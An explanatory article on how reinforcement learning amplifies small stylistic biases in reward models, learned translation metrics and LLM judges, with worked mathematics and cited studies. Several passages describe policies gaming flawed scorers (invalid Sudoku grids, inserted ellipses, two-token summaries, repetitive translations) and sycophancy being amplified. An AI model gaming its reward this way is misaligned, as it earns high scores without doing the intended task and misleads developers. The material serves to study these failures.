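# How reinforcement learning amplifies the stylistic preferences of reward models

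## Reward models, learned metrics and how they train a language model

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in building a language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring program gives each answer a number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For translation, summarisation and conversation, the scoring program is usually a second neural network, here called the scorer, that predicts how people would rate a text. The language model being trained is called the policy in reinforcement learning. A scorer that rates one style slightly above another can change how the policy writes, even when nobody asked for that style.

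In a constructed example, the German sentence *Er wartete drei Tage auf den Brief* can be accurately translated as "He waited three days for the letter" or "Three days did he await the letter". The German is plain modern prose, so a human translator would ordinarily choose the plain version, and before training the policy does too, 98 times in 100. Suppose the scorer gives the plain translation 0.86 and the archaic one 0.88. Few people would notice that gap in a table of results, but training compares the policy's outputs with one another many thousands of times, and the archaic version keeps scoring slightly higher. By the end, the policy writes "did he await" in news reports and instruction manuals as readily as in novels. A reviewer who checks any single output finds no translation error.

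Linguists use the word register for the variety of language that suits a situation, such as colloquial, formal, literary or archaic. A trait is any measurable property of an output, such as its length or the presence of an archaic word, and a register usually appears as a bundle of traits. Stylistic bias is a fault in the scorer, a tendency to rate one style above another when content and quality are equal, worth 0.02 in the example. Stylistic drift is a change during training in how often the policy uses a style, when the task did not require that change. Either can occur without the other. For instance, a scorer biased towards archaic English causes no drift if the policy never produces any. Drift also need not involve reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what the designers intended, because the archaic translation is still a good translation.

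### Why these tasks need a learned scorer

In mathematics, a short program can score a solution by comparing its final answer with an answer key, so the wording doesn't affect the score. Other tasks have no answer key. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two competent poems. No rule determines which is better, so developers usually try to predict which one readers would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives summarisation and poetry as typical tasks for which developers train a model on human preferences and use its output as the reward. For creative writing, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes recent work that uses a general language model to provide the reward.

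Machine translations can be scored by comparing them with human ones. The older metric BLEU counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human reference, but a sentence has many good translations and the reference is only one of them. For literary translation, Wang, Meng and Zhou (2025), in *Deep Reasoning Translation via Reinforcement Learning*, chose a language model as judge because they found that good reference translations are very hard to collect, preference data are expensive, and no simple rule can judge a translation.

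Learned scorers did bring real gains. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained translation models to raise BLEURT, a metric fitted to human ratings. BLEURT scores rose by more than 10% on all four language pairs, while BLEU fell. Human evaluators found that the new translations tended to convey more of the source, and more accurately, despite the lower BLEU scores.

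The drawback is that style can now affect the score. A program that checks an arithmetic answer tests one number and ignores the surrounding prose, but a scorer for translations or poems has to evaluate every word, because wording is part of what makes them good.

### Reward models

A reward model turns comparisons between answers into a score for a single answer. Developers generate two or more answers to each prompt and ask people which they prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for this, with four to nine answers per prompt for raters to rank. The developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that produces one number, and adjust the weights until the numbers fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

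$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 0.2 gives about 55%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons, which penalises the model for scoring a rejected answer above the chosen one.

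Lambert points out that only the differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A raw score of 3.1 therefore means nothing by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons it was not fitted to and by the behaviour it produces downstream.

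The same formula shows how a slight preference among raters becomes a consistent one in the reward model. If raters choose the archaic of two equally good translations 55 times in 100, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.2 in favour of the archaic one. A reward model that fits this pattern well then scores the archaic version higher by that amount in every similar pair. The 45 choices of the plain version make the gap smaller but don't change which translation scores higher.

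### Learned metrics and quality estimation

Translation researchers usually collect ratings of single translations, and a learned metric is a network that predicts those ratings. In the best-known family, introduced in *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), a pretrained multilingual network converts the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference into vectors. A small second network maps combinations of these vectors to a score, and training minimises the squared difference between that score and the human rating. Rei and colleagues also trained a variant on pairs of translations in which raters had ranked one above the other, and this variant closely resembles a reward model.

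*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of rating. In direct assessment, raters, who are mostly non-experts, score a translation from 0 to 100. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme (MQM), professional translators mark each error, and a minor error generally adds 1 point and a major error 5. In a newer protocol, expert raters mark the errors and also give an overall score. Style enters these data explicitly as well as through raters' unspoken tastes. The MQM ratings behind one of the original COMET models had "style" as one of three main error types, alongside fluency and accuracy.

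In quality estimation, the network scores a translation from the source sentence alone, without a reference. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes COMET-Kiwi, the quality-estimation version of COMET, as the same kind of model with the reference left out of the input. This is convenient for reinforcement learning because any text in the source language can then be used as training material.

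Quality estimation, which scores a translation without a reference, is almost as accurate as scoring with one on the usual tests. MetricX-25, a recent Google metric built on a 12-billion-parameter language model, can do both. Juraska and colleagues also trained a separate version for each case and measured how often each version ranked pairs of translations the same way human raters did, ties included. The version with references agreed with the raters about 56% of the time for English–German, 69% for English–Spanish and 58% for Japanese–Chinese, and the version without references was within about one percentage point on each. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human ratings. Still, when two translations are close in quality, current metrics are far from reliable at predicting which one people would choose, and a small stylistic bias can easily determine which one scores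 higher.

A reference also provides an example of the right register in the target language, a benefit that these accuracy figures do not capture. If the human translator wrote "He waited three days for the letter", that sentence shows how plain the English should be, whereas quality estimation has to infer this from the German sentence alone.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no additional training. The developer writes a prompt containing the task, the answer and grading instructions, and a general language model returns a verdict. Some judges compare two answers. A widely used prompt for this, which Lambert reproduces, instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and to disregard length. Other judges grade one answer at a time. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate Chinese translations of English literary sentences from 0 to 100, with descriptions of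 what scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 mean. The descriptions cover fluency, naturalness and faithful meaning, but not whether the register of the Chinese matches that of the English, so the judge's own habits determine how register affects the score.

A rubric limits the judge's discretion. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate list of weighted criteria for each question. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This suits medical and scientific questions, where a checklist can cover much of what makes an answer good, but it is harder to see what a checklist for a poem would include.

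### One training step

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) illustrates the whole loop. The policy was NLLB-200, an open translation model covering some 200 languages. At each step it randomly sampled several different translations of one English sentence. Two networks, COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE, scored each candidate, and the reward was the average of the two scores. LaBSE measures how similar two sentences in different languages are in meaning. An update to the weights then raised the probability of the candidates that had scored above the average for that sentence and lowered the probability of the rest. This training used no human translations, yet the policy improved on all 13 target languages by chrF++, a measure of character overlap with human references that was not part of the reward, so the training brought real improvements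 along with any stylistic drift.

The general aim of this kind of training is a sum of two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score that the policy $\pi$ earns for its answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over answers that the current policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are the same and large when the current policy often writes answers that the reference policy would almost never have written. The strength $\beta$ sets how much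 this penalty counts against the score. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this problem, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. This exponential growth is why small preferences are amplified.

The KL penalty slows change of any kind. It penalizes a shift into archaic English as much as an equally improbable improvement in accuracy. Lambert notes that many developers have switched the penalty off for reasoning models, which are trained mostly with rewards from checkable answers.

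Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common choice of algorithm. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages that answer. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model. Every word in an answer receives the same advantage, so the algorithm reinforces "did he await" along with the rest of the sentence, whichever part earned the score.

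When nothing else separates the answers, dividing by the standard deviation makes a slight bias affect training as much as a strong one. Suppose the policy translates the German sentence eight times, and the scorer gives seven plain versions 0.86 and one archaic version 0.88. The archaic version gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each plain one about −0.4. The advantages would be the same if the gap were 0.2 instead of 0.02. Real groups also vary in accuracy and fluency, which dilutes the effect. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division altogether. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues kept it but added 0.0001 to the divisor, because late in training the scores within a group sometimes became almost identical and the division would have magnified noise. An addition that small would barely change the advantages in the example.

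*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) observes that if all the scores in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the group, even if every answer in it is wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to want scorers that make fine distinctions. Zhang and colleagues trained small models with GRPO on eight answers per question, and compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they were not consistently more accurate as judgments. This modest advantage comes with a problem for style, because a true-or-false verdict would often leave the plain and the archaic translation tied, whereas a learned metric with a continuous score will almost never do so.

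In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers, the scorer rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights, so any stylistic tilt disappears when the selection stops. Only the order of the scores matters, so an archaic translation reaches the user whether it leads by 0.02 or 0.2. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the winners, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, for which Lambert says 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt is typical.

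## How a scorer comes to prefer a style

A scorer can pick up a stylistic bias from the people who rated its training texts, from the mix of texts they rated, or from the language model developers adapted to build it. Any of these could explain why "did he await" scores 0.02 higher than the plain translation.

### Raters' tastes and circumstances

Raters may simply like the style. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether such a preference explains why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. One version was only pretrained, and the other was also trained on human preferences. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained version's text and 51.4 times in the other's.

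They then tested whether people like the overused words. For each of 30 abstracts, they picked two machine-written versions of similar length, one with many of these words and one with few. The participants came from the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and they chose the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1.

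The statistical support for this preference is weaker than it looks. The main test gives p < 0.01, but it treats all the ratings as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but its reported significance test compares the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%, the rate expected by chance. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, so chance could still explain the result. Participants also chose the rich version less often when it contained "nuanced" (46.6%) than in the other pairs (54.5%), perhaps because the word had become conspicuous.

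What raters choose may also depend on the state they are in. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained stress may come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction $f$ of the ratings come from raters in that state, and the state raises the probability of choosing such a reply by $\delta$, the probability across the whole dataset becomes

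$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the stress. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even choice shifts to 53 against 47, and the fitted reward gap grows from zero to 0.12. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions and leaves a shared shift where it was. Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to measure. In one of their illustrations, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as 48 independent raters. All these figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured the effect in a real system, and most public evidence of strain on data workers comes from content moderation, with little from preference ranking.

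Attitudes to language varieties could enter reward models in the same way. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. It used a set of rules to convert text from RewardBench into AAL. RewardBench is a standard set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. On the AAL text, the models' accuracy at picking the chosen answer fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. Every model scored mainstream English above the AAL version of the same text, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Mainstream replies scored higher even when the prompt was in AAL.

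Results were much less uniform on pairs written by people, where nine models scored the AAL version significantly higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Both tests are imperfect because the human-written pairs come mostly from social media and have no prompts, while rule-based conversion can produce unnatural sentences, which a scorer might mark down for reasons unrelated to dialect. The results also don't show that raters disliked AAL. *Rejected Dialects* offers a different partial explanation, that preference datasets contain very little of it.

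### Styles that accompany quality

A style can correlate with quality in the training data without contributing to it. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* with Sudoku, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. The policy completed a partly filled grid, and the scorer estimated the probability that the result was valid. They trained the scorer on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, and 99.9% of the invalid ones had a repeated number in the last row. A scorer could therefore do very well by checking only the last row, and this one reached 99.9% accuracy on grids set aside from training. The policy trained against it mostly wrote last rows without repeats. Of the grids with such a row, 92.8% were invalid, and these invalid grids still scored 0.98 out of 1 on average.

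Pang and colleagues found the same pattern in real translation data. They trained a scorer to predict whether each word was free of error, using Chinese–English translations in which professionals had marked the errors under the MQM scheme. The professionals had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU never exceeded 21.0 in these runs, compared with 23.1 for a model trained in the ordinary way. In another run the favoured word was "conduct", which made up 0.01% of the words in the ratings but was unmarked about 95% of the time. The policy began to write that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus.

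*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons of chat assistants' answers from Skywork, a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Raters may have wanted these features, or the better answers may have happened to have them, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and asked people to judge them. Across five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), people tended slightly to choose the answer with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score the answer with more of it higher (+0.36).

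### Patterned errors in the ratings

Random rating errors weaken what a scorer learns without favouring any style, but errors that share a feature can teach it to reward that feature. In another Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues used 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. They made 500 of the "valid" labels wrong (0.05% of the data), and only those 500 grids ended in 7.

The resulting scorer was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, but it judged every one of 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7 to be valid. The policy trained against it soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7. Its average score was above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A policy that instead learned by imitating the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, still produced valid grids 74.7% of the time, so the bad labels did much less damage without optimisation against the scorer.

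Real raters may make systematic errors when they have no firm opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer anyway, basing their answers on cues such as the wording or order of the options. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm judgments, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. That dataset didn't cover style, but Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may similarly take certain words as a sign of quality.

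### Text outside the training data

A scorer returns a number for any text, including kinds of text absent from its training data. In a further Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues trained the scorer only on grids that ended in 1. It was 96.5% accurate on held-out grids of that kind. It accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. A policy trained against this scorer reached scores above 0.8 even though fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

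Researchers reproduced the problem with two scorers for real text. One was a classifier, 79% accurate, that judged whether a summary was faithful to a set of news articles. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens (words or pieces of words). After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had two tokens or fewer. A summary that short can hardly contradict an article, and nothing in the classifier's training data showed that such a summary is useless.

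The other scorer was BLEURT, the learned metric that Shu and colleagues had used with some success. BLEURT had learned from 247,157 rated translations, and only 58 of them had more than 40% of their three-token sequences repeated. While the translation model was being trained on long source texts, BLEURT gave translations that repetitive an average of 42.7, and gave those with less than 20% repetition 42.3. The overall BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5 with training, while the long translations became steadily more repetitive. Raters had never rewarded repetition, but they had hardly ever seen it, so the metric had little data for learning to penalize it.

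### Tastes inherited from the base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, and preference training doesn't erase everything it had learned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma by having each model score every item in its vocabulary as a one-word answer. In one case, the same developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

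Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical settings. The gap between the two narrowed early on but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Closing most of it took around 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the other two. This is good evidence that a base model's leanings can persist through preference training. But these leanings concern values, and Christian and colleagues think preference training handles style and tone well. Whether a preference for a particular register would persist to the same degree is an open question.

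An LLM judge is usually a chat model that has already been through preference training. It gets no separate training for scoring, so its existing preferences carry over into its scores. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research which found that judges appear to favour their own writing because they give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper also cites findings that judges favour models related to them by training data or lineage, and that a judge of creative writing preferred typical AI style to less predictable human prose.

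### Why held-out accuracy misses the bias

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Pang and colleagues' Sudoku scorers had accuracies between 96.5% and 99.9% on this check, but every one of them ruined the policy trained with it.

One reason a test can miss a scorer's preference for a style is that the preference affects few of the test pairs. If a feature matters in a fraction $q$ of the pairs, getting all of those pairs wrong lowers accuracy by at most $q$. Suppose ten pairs in a test set of 10,000 match a flawed archaic translation with a better plain one. If a scorer that would otherwise be right 80% of the time gets all ten wrong, its accuracy falls by less than 0.1 percentage points, while random variation in which pairs were chosen for the test set changes it by about 0.4 points. Such pairs are rare because few of the texts that people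 rated were archaic, but once a policy has learned to write archaic English, most of what the scorer has to judge resembles them.

Accuracy also depends only on which of two texts scored higher. A bias of 0.02 can reverse the order only when the two scores would otherwise be within 0.02 of each other, so a test that pairs clearly better answers with clearly worse ones can't detect it.

A larger test set solves neither problem if the people who labelled it share the bias. If the raters choose the archaic of two equally good translations 55 times in 100, a scorer that always favours the archaic version agrees with 55% of their labels. A scorer with no stylistic preference has to guess and agrees with 50%, so it scores lower on the test. The same thing happened with the grids ending in 7. The held-out grids came from the same data, including its wrong labels, so the test counted the scorer's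 error as correct.

### Literary and archaic wording

None of these experiments tested archaic English, so applying their results to it takes some inference. Raters who skim might take a phrase like "did he await" as a mark of skill. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also cites evidence that raters favour familiar text in human preference data, which would count against archaic phrasing.

The MQM translation ratings that Pang and colleagues used cover human reference translations as well as machine ones. If the human translations earned better ratings and also contained more literary vocabulary, a scorer could learn to reward that vocabulary. A rare literary word that professionals seldom marked as an error would then be in the same position as "conduct". Raters could add to this effect if they left odd word order unmarked because they were unsure whether it was a mistake or a deliberate choice.

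If the ratings include hardly any archaic text, the scorer could rate such text high or low. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that learned metrics work poorly on literary translation and are a weak guide to perceived literary quality. Pretraining might also affect the score, since language models learn from many old novels, but that alone doesn't show whether archaic wording will score well.

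Researchers therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for each scorer, and one scorer can favour a style that another marks down. Wang and colleagues attribute high rewards for classical-style Chinese to a bias in their judge, DeepSeek-V3, while COMET-Kiwi tended to score such translations low. One of their examples is a sentence by O. Henry in which a character, once it is light enough, orders a window shade raised. COMET-Kiwi gave a plain translation 81.7 and a classical one 57.6. The plain version has her order the curtains drawn shut, which reverses the meaning. The classical version correctly has the shade rolled up, though it mistranslates the daylight as clearing weather. The plain version's 24-point lead is hard to explain by accuracy.

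### When a preferred style counts as quality

*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, acknowledges that answer style sways votes and is difficult to separate from genuine preference. A scorer that learns to favor the style raters vote for may therefore not have learned what it was meant to learn, although one could argue that a style raters prefer is part of quality.

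Some stylistic preferences are largely justified. In controlled pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, both reward models and people strongly favoured lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs. Calling that preference a bias would mean overruling the readers. Archaic wording is likewise a merit when translating an archaic source.

The argument that reward models learned their stylistic preferences from people fails for jargon and vagueness, where the models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs. It also fails for preferences that came from the base model and for high scores given to kinds of text that no rater ever saw, because in those cases there was no human preference to learn.

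A scorer that perfectly fits its raters' real preferences may still favor a style that annoys many users. Juzek and Ward point out that raters often work in the Global South, whereas complaints about "delve" have come mostly from the Global North. Developers also can't safely guess what a group of users wants. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which speakers of African American Language (AAL) rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used mainstream English.

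A preference is also specific to the setting in which someone expressed it. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a preference as genuine when it is stable over time and doesn't change when the question is reworded, and accept that training on a weak but consistent preference can be defensible. By that standard, a 55% preference for "did he await" might qualify. But the raters judged one sentence at a time, and nobody asked them whether they wanted the same wording throughout an instruction manual. A scorer that gives every archaic sentence the same bonus applies their choice to texts they never considered.

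## How training finds and amplifies the preference

A scorer's preference for archaic English has no effect until the policy writes some. The style spreads in two stages. The first is discovery, when the policy happens to sample an archaic translation and the scorer rates it. Discovery depends on how often the policy already uses the style and how many samples the developers draw. The second is amplification, when the updates make such translations more likely, so later samples contain more of them. This depends mainly on how large the style's bonus is compared with everything else that influences an update.

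### Discovery

In the running example, the policy starts out writing archaic English 2 times in 100. The probability that a GRPO group of eight translations contains at least one archaic version is

$$1 - 0.98^8 \approx 0.149,$$

or about one group in seven. In the other groups all eight translations are plain, so the scorer's taste for archaic wording can't affect the update. But a training step covers many prompts. With 16 prompts and eight translations of each, at least one of the 128 translations is archaic in 92% of steps. Over 1,000 steps the scorer rates about 2,500 archaic translations, even if training never makes them more common.

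For a style that starts at one in 100,000, the same run would produce about one example. Training can therefore miss a huge bonus for such a style, yet apply a tiny bonus thousands of times to a style that starts at 2%. As a result, two developers who train different policies with the same scorer may see different styles become dominant. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration, meaning what a policy tries during training, determines which behaviour the reward function evaluates.

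The average of 2% may also hide large differences between prompts. The policy might use archaic English in 10% of sentences from old novels and almost never in instruction manuals. Discovery then happens in the novels, and the habit can reach the manuals through the network's weights, which all prompts share. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which analyses how reasoning models collapse onto a few strategies, derives an update rule that makes this explicit. In simplified notation and without its noise term, the change in the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

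$$\Delta \pi(y|x) \approx \eta\, \pi(y|x) \sum_{x',\,y'} \pi(y'|x')\, K(y, y')\, A(y').$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A(y')$ is how strongly training reinforces another answer $y'$, and $K(y,y')$ is how much an update on $y'$ carries over to $y$. If $K$ is positive for two archaic sentences, one in a novel and one in a manual, reinforcing the first also makes the second more likely. The same carry-over could help a policy discover a style it almost never writes. A scorer that rewards formal English might first make the policy more formal, and phrases that used to occur once in 100,000 answers might then become common enough to sample. The factor $\pi(y|x)$ slows this discovery, because any single update adds little to the absolute probability of a rare answer.

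### How far a bonus can carry a style

The training objective has an exact solution, which shows where amplification would end if training ran to completion. For one prompt, with the KL divergence written out, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now define a new policy by multiplying each answer's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by a constant $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to one:

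$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for this objective. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting.

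Suppose the archaic and plain translations are equally good and the scorer gives the archaic ones a bonus of $b$. All the other factors cancel, and the odds of archaic to plain grow by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. With a bonus of 0.5 and starting odds of 2 to 98, the result depends heavily on the strength of the KL penalty:

| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds grow | Final share of archaic translations |
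|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.8% |

Reducing $\beta$ fivefold takes the style from occasional use to most sentences. Only the ratio of the bonus to $\beta$ matters, so the size of a bias alone doesn't determine whether it is negligible. For example, a bonus of 0.02 with $\beta = 0.004$ also ends at 75%.

The raters' 55% preference for archaic wording produced a reward gap of 0.2. By the same formula, with $\beta = 0.05$, this gap raises the policy's share of archaic responses from 2% to about 53%. The objective turns the raters' slight preference into a 26-fold increase that they never asked for.

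If accuracy varies in the same way among archaic and plain translations, its effect on the two totals cancels and the final odds stay the same. An accuracy penalty can offset the bonus only if archaic translations tend to be less accurate.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same solution to work out when training makes any given behaviour more common. Their main concern is sycophancy, here the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has expressed, but the mathematics applies equally to a style. Let $p$ be the share of answers with the trait under the reference policy. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the trait and $m_0$ the average over answers without it. The trait's share then changes by

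$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

The trait spreads exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. When $\beta$ is large, and optimisation is therefore weak, this condition reduces to answers with the trait scoring higher on average than answers without it.

Average scores can mislead under stronger optimisation, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose nine in ten archaic translations score 1 point below the plain ones and the tenth scores 1 point above, so that archaic translations score 0.8 points lower on average. If they start with a 2% share, that share shrinks with $\beta = 1$ but grows to 10% with $\beta = 0.25$, because the few excellent archaic translations outweigh all the poor ones. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar counterexample and find that real reward distributions for sycophantic and corrective answers can differ in how skewed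 they are. A developer who compares only the average scores of two styles could therefore wrongly predict which one training will amplify.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the policy nearly always makes the same choice. It is 0.0196 when a habit appears in 2% of outputs and 0.25 when it appears in 50%, so weak optimisation shifts the more common habit about 13 times as far. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a policy that stays confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes has little sycophancy to amplify. By analogy, a stylistic bias has little to amplify in a policy that reliably matches the register of the source. This protection fails under strong optimisation, as the last row of the table shows.

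In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, such reward gaps were common and caused drift in every configuration tested. They also note that practical algorithms only approximate the ideal solution, and only when they run close to convergence with a sufficiently flexible model. Developers often stop much earlier, so the table shows the direction of drift and a possible endpoint, but not how long training takes to reach it.

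Best-of-N amplifies the preference more simply. If 2% of the policy's translations are archaic and these always score above plain ones, the user receives an archaic translation whenever at least one of the N samples is archaic. This happens 14.9% of the time with eight samples and 45% with 30. The effect compounds if the developers fine-tune the policy on the selected translations and repeat the procedure. Assuming the policy reproduces the styles of those translations in proportion, three rounds with eight samples raise the archaic share from 2% to 15%, then 73%, then more than 99.9%.

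### What GRPO does to a small gap

In the ideal solution, the size of the bonus matters a great deal. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can remove that dependence, and a short calculation shows why. Take a group of eight in which seven plain translations tie and one archaic translation scores higher by some amount $d$. The group's average is $d/8$ above the plain score, so the archaic translation is $7d/8$ above average and each plain one is $d/8$ below. The standard deviation is

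$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{8}\left[\left(\frac{7d}{8}\right)^2 + 7\left(\frac{d}{8}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{\sqrt{7}\,d}{8}.$$

The archaic translation's advantage is therefore

$$\frac{7d/8}{\sqrt{7}\,d/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65.$$

The gap $d$ cancels if we ignore the tiny constant in the divisor. Some implementations use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which changes 2.65 to 2.47, but $d$ still cancels.

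If $k$ of the eight translations are archaic and the translations are otherwise equal, each archaic one has an advantage of $\sqrt{(8-k)/k}$. This advantage is largest for a lone archaic translation and falls to 1 when the group is evenly split. But groups containing both styles become much more common as the archaic style spreads, rising from 15% of groups at a 2% share to 99% at a 50% share. Growth therefore starts slowly and accelerates. Such rich-get-richer dynamics are one of the main ideas in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which studies how the starting policy affects reinforcement learning.

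The same arithmetic makes the style hard to remove once nearly every translation has it. When 98% of translations are archaic, only one group in seven contains a plain one. If the developers then replaced the scorer with an unbiased one, the scores would no longer favour either style, and only the KL penalty would pull the policy back towards its original 2% of archaic translations. Even a scorer that gave archaic English lower scores would have no effect on the style in six groups out of seven, because every translation in them would be archaic.

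Real groups rarely contain seven identical scores. Suppose the quality of the translations varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one of the eight is archaic. A bonus of 0.02 gives that translation an average advantage of about 0.36, while a bonus of 0.2 gives it more than 2, so the size of the bonus matters again. In any single group, random variation in quality outweighs the smaller bonus. Over many groups, though, the random variation tends to cancel out while the bonus adds up. After 100 groups, the smaller bonus has contributed about 36 to the archaic translations' total advantage, while random variation has typically added or subtracted about 10.

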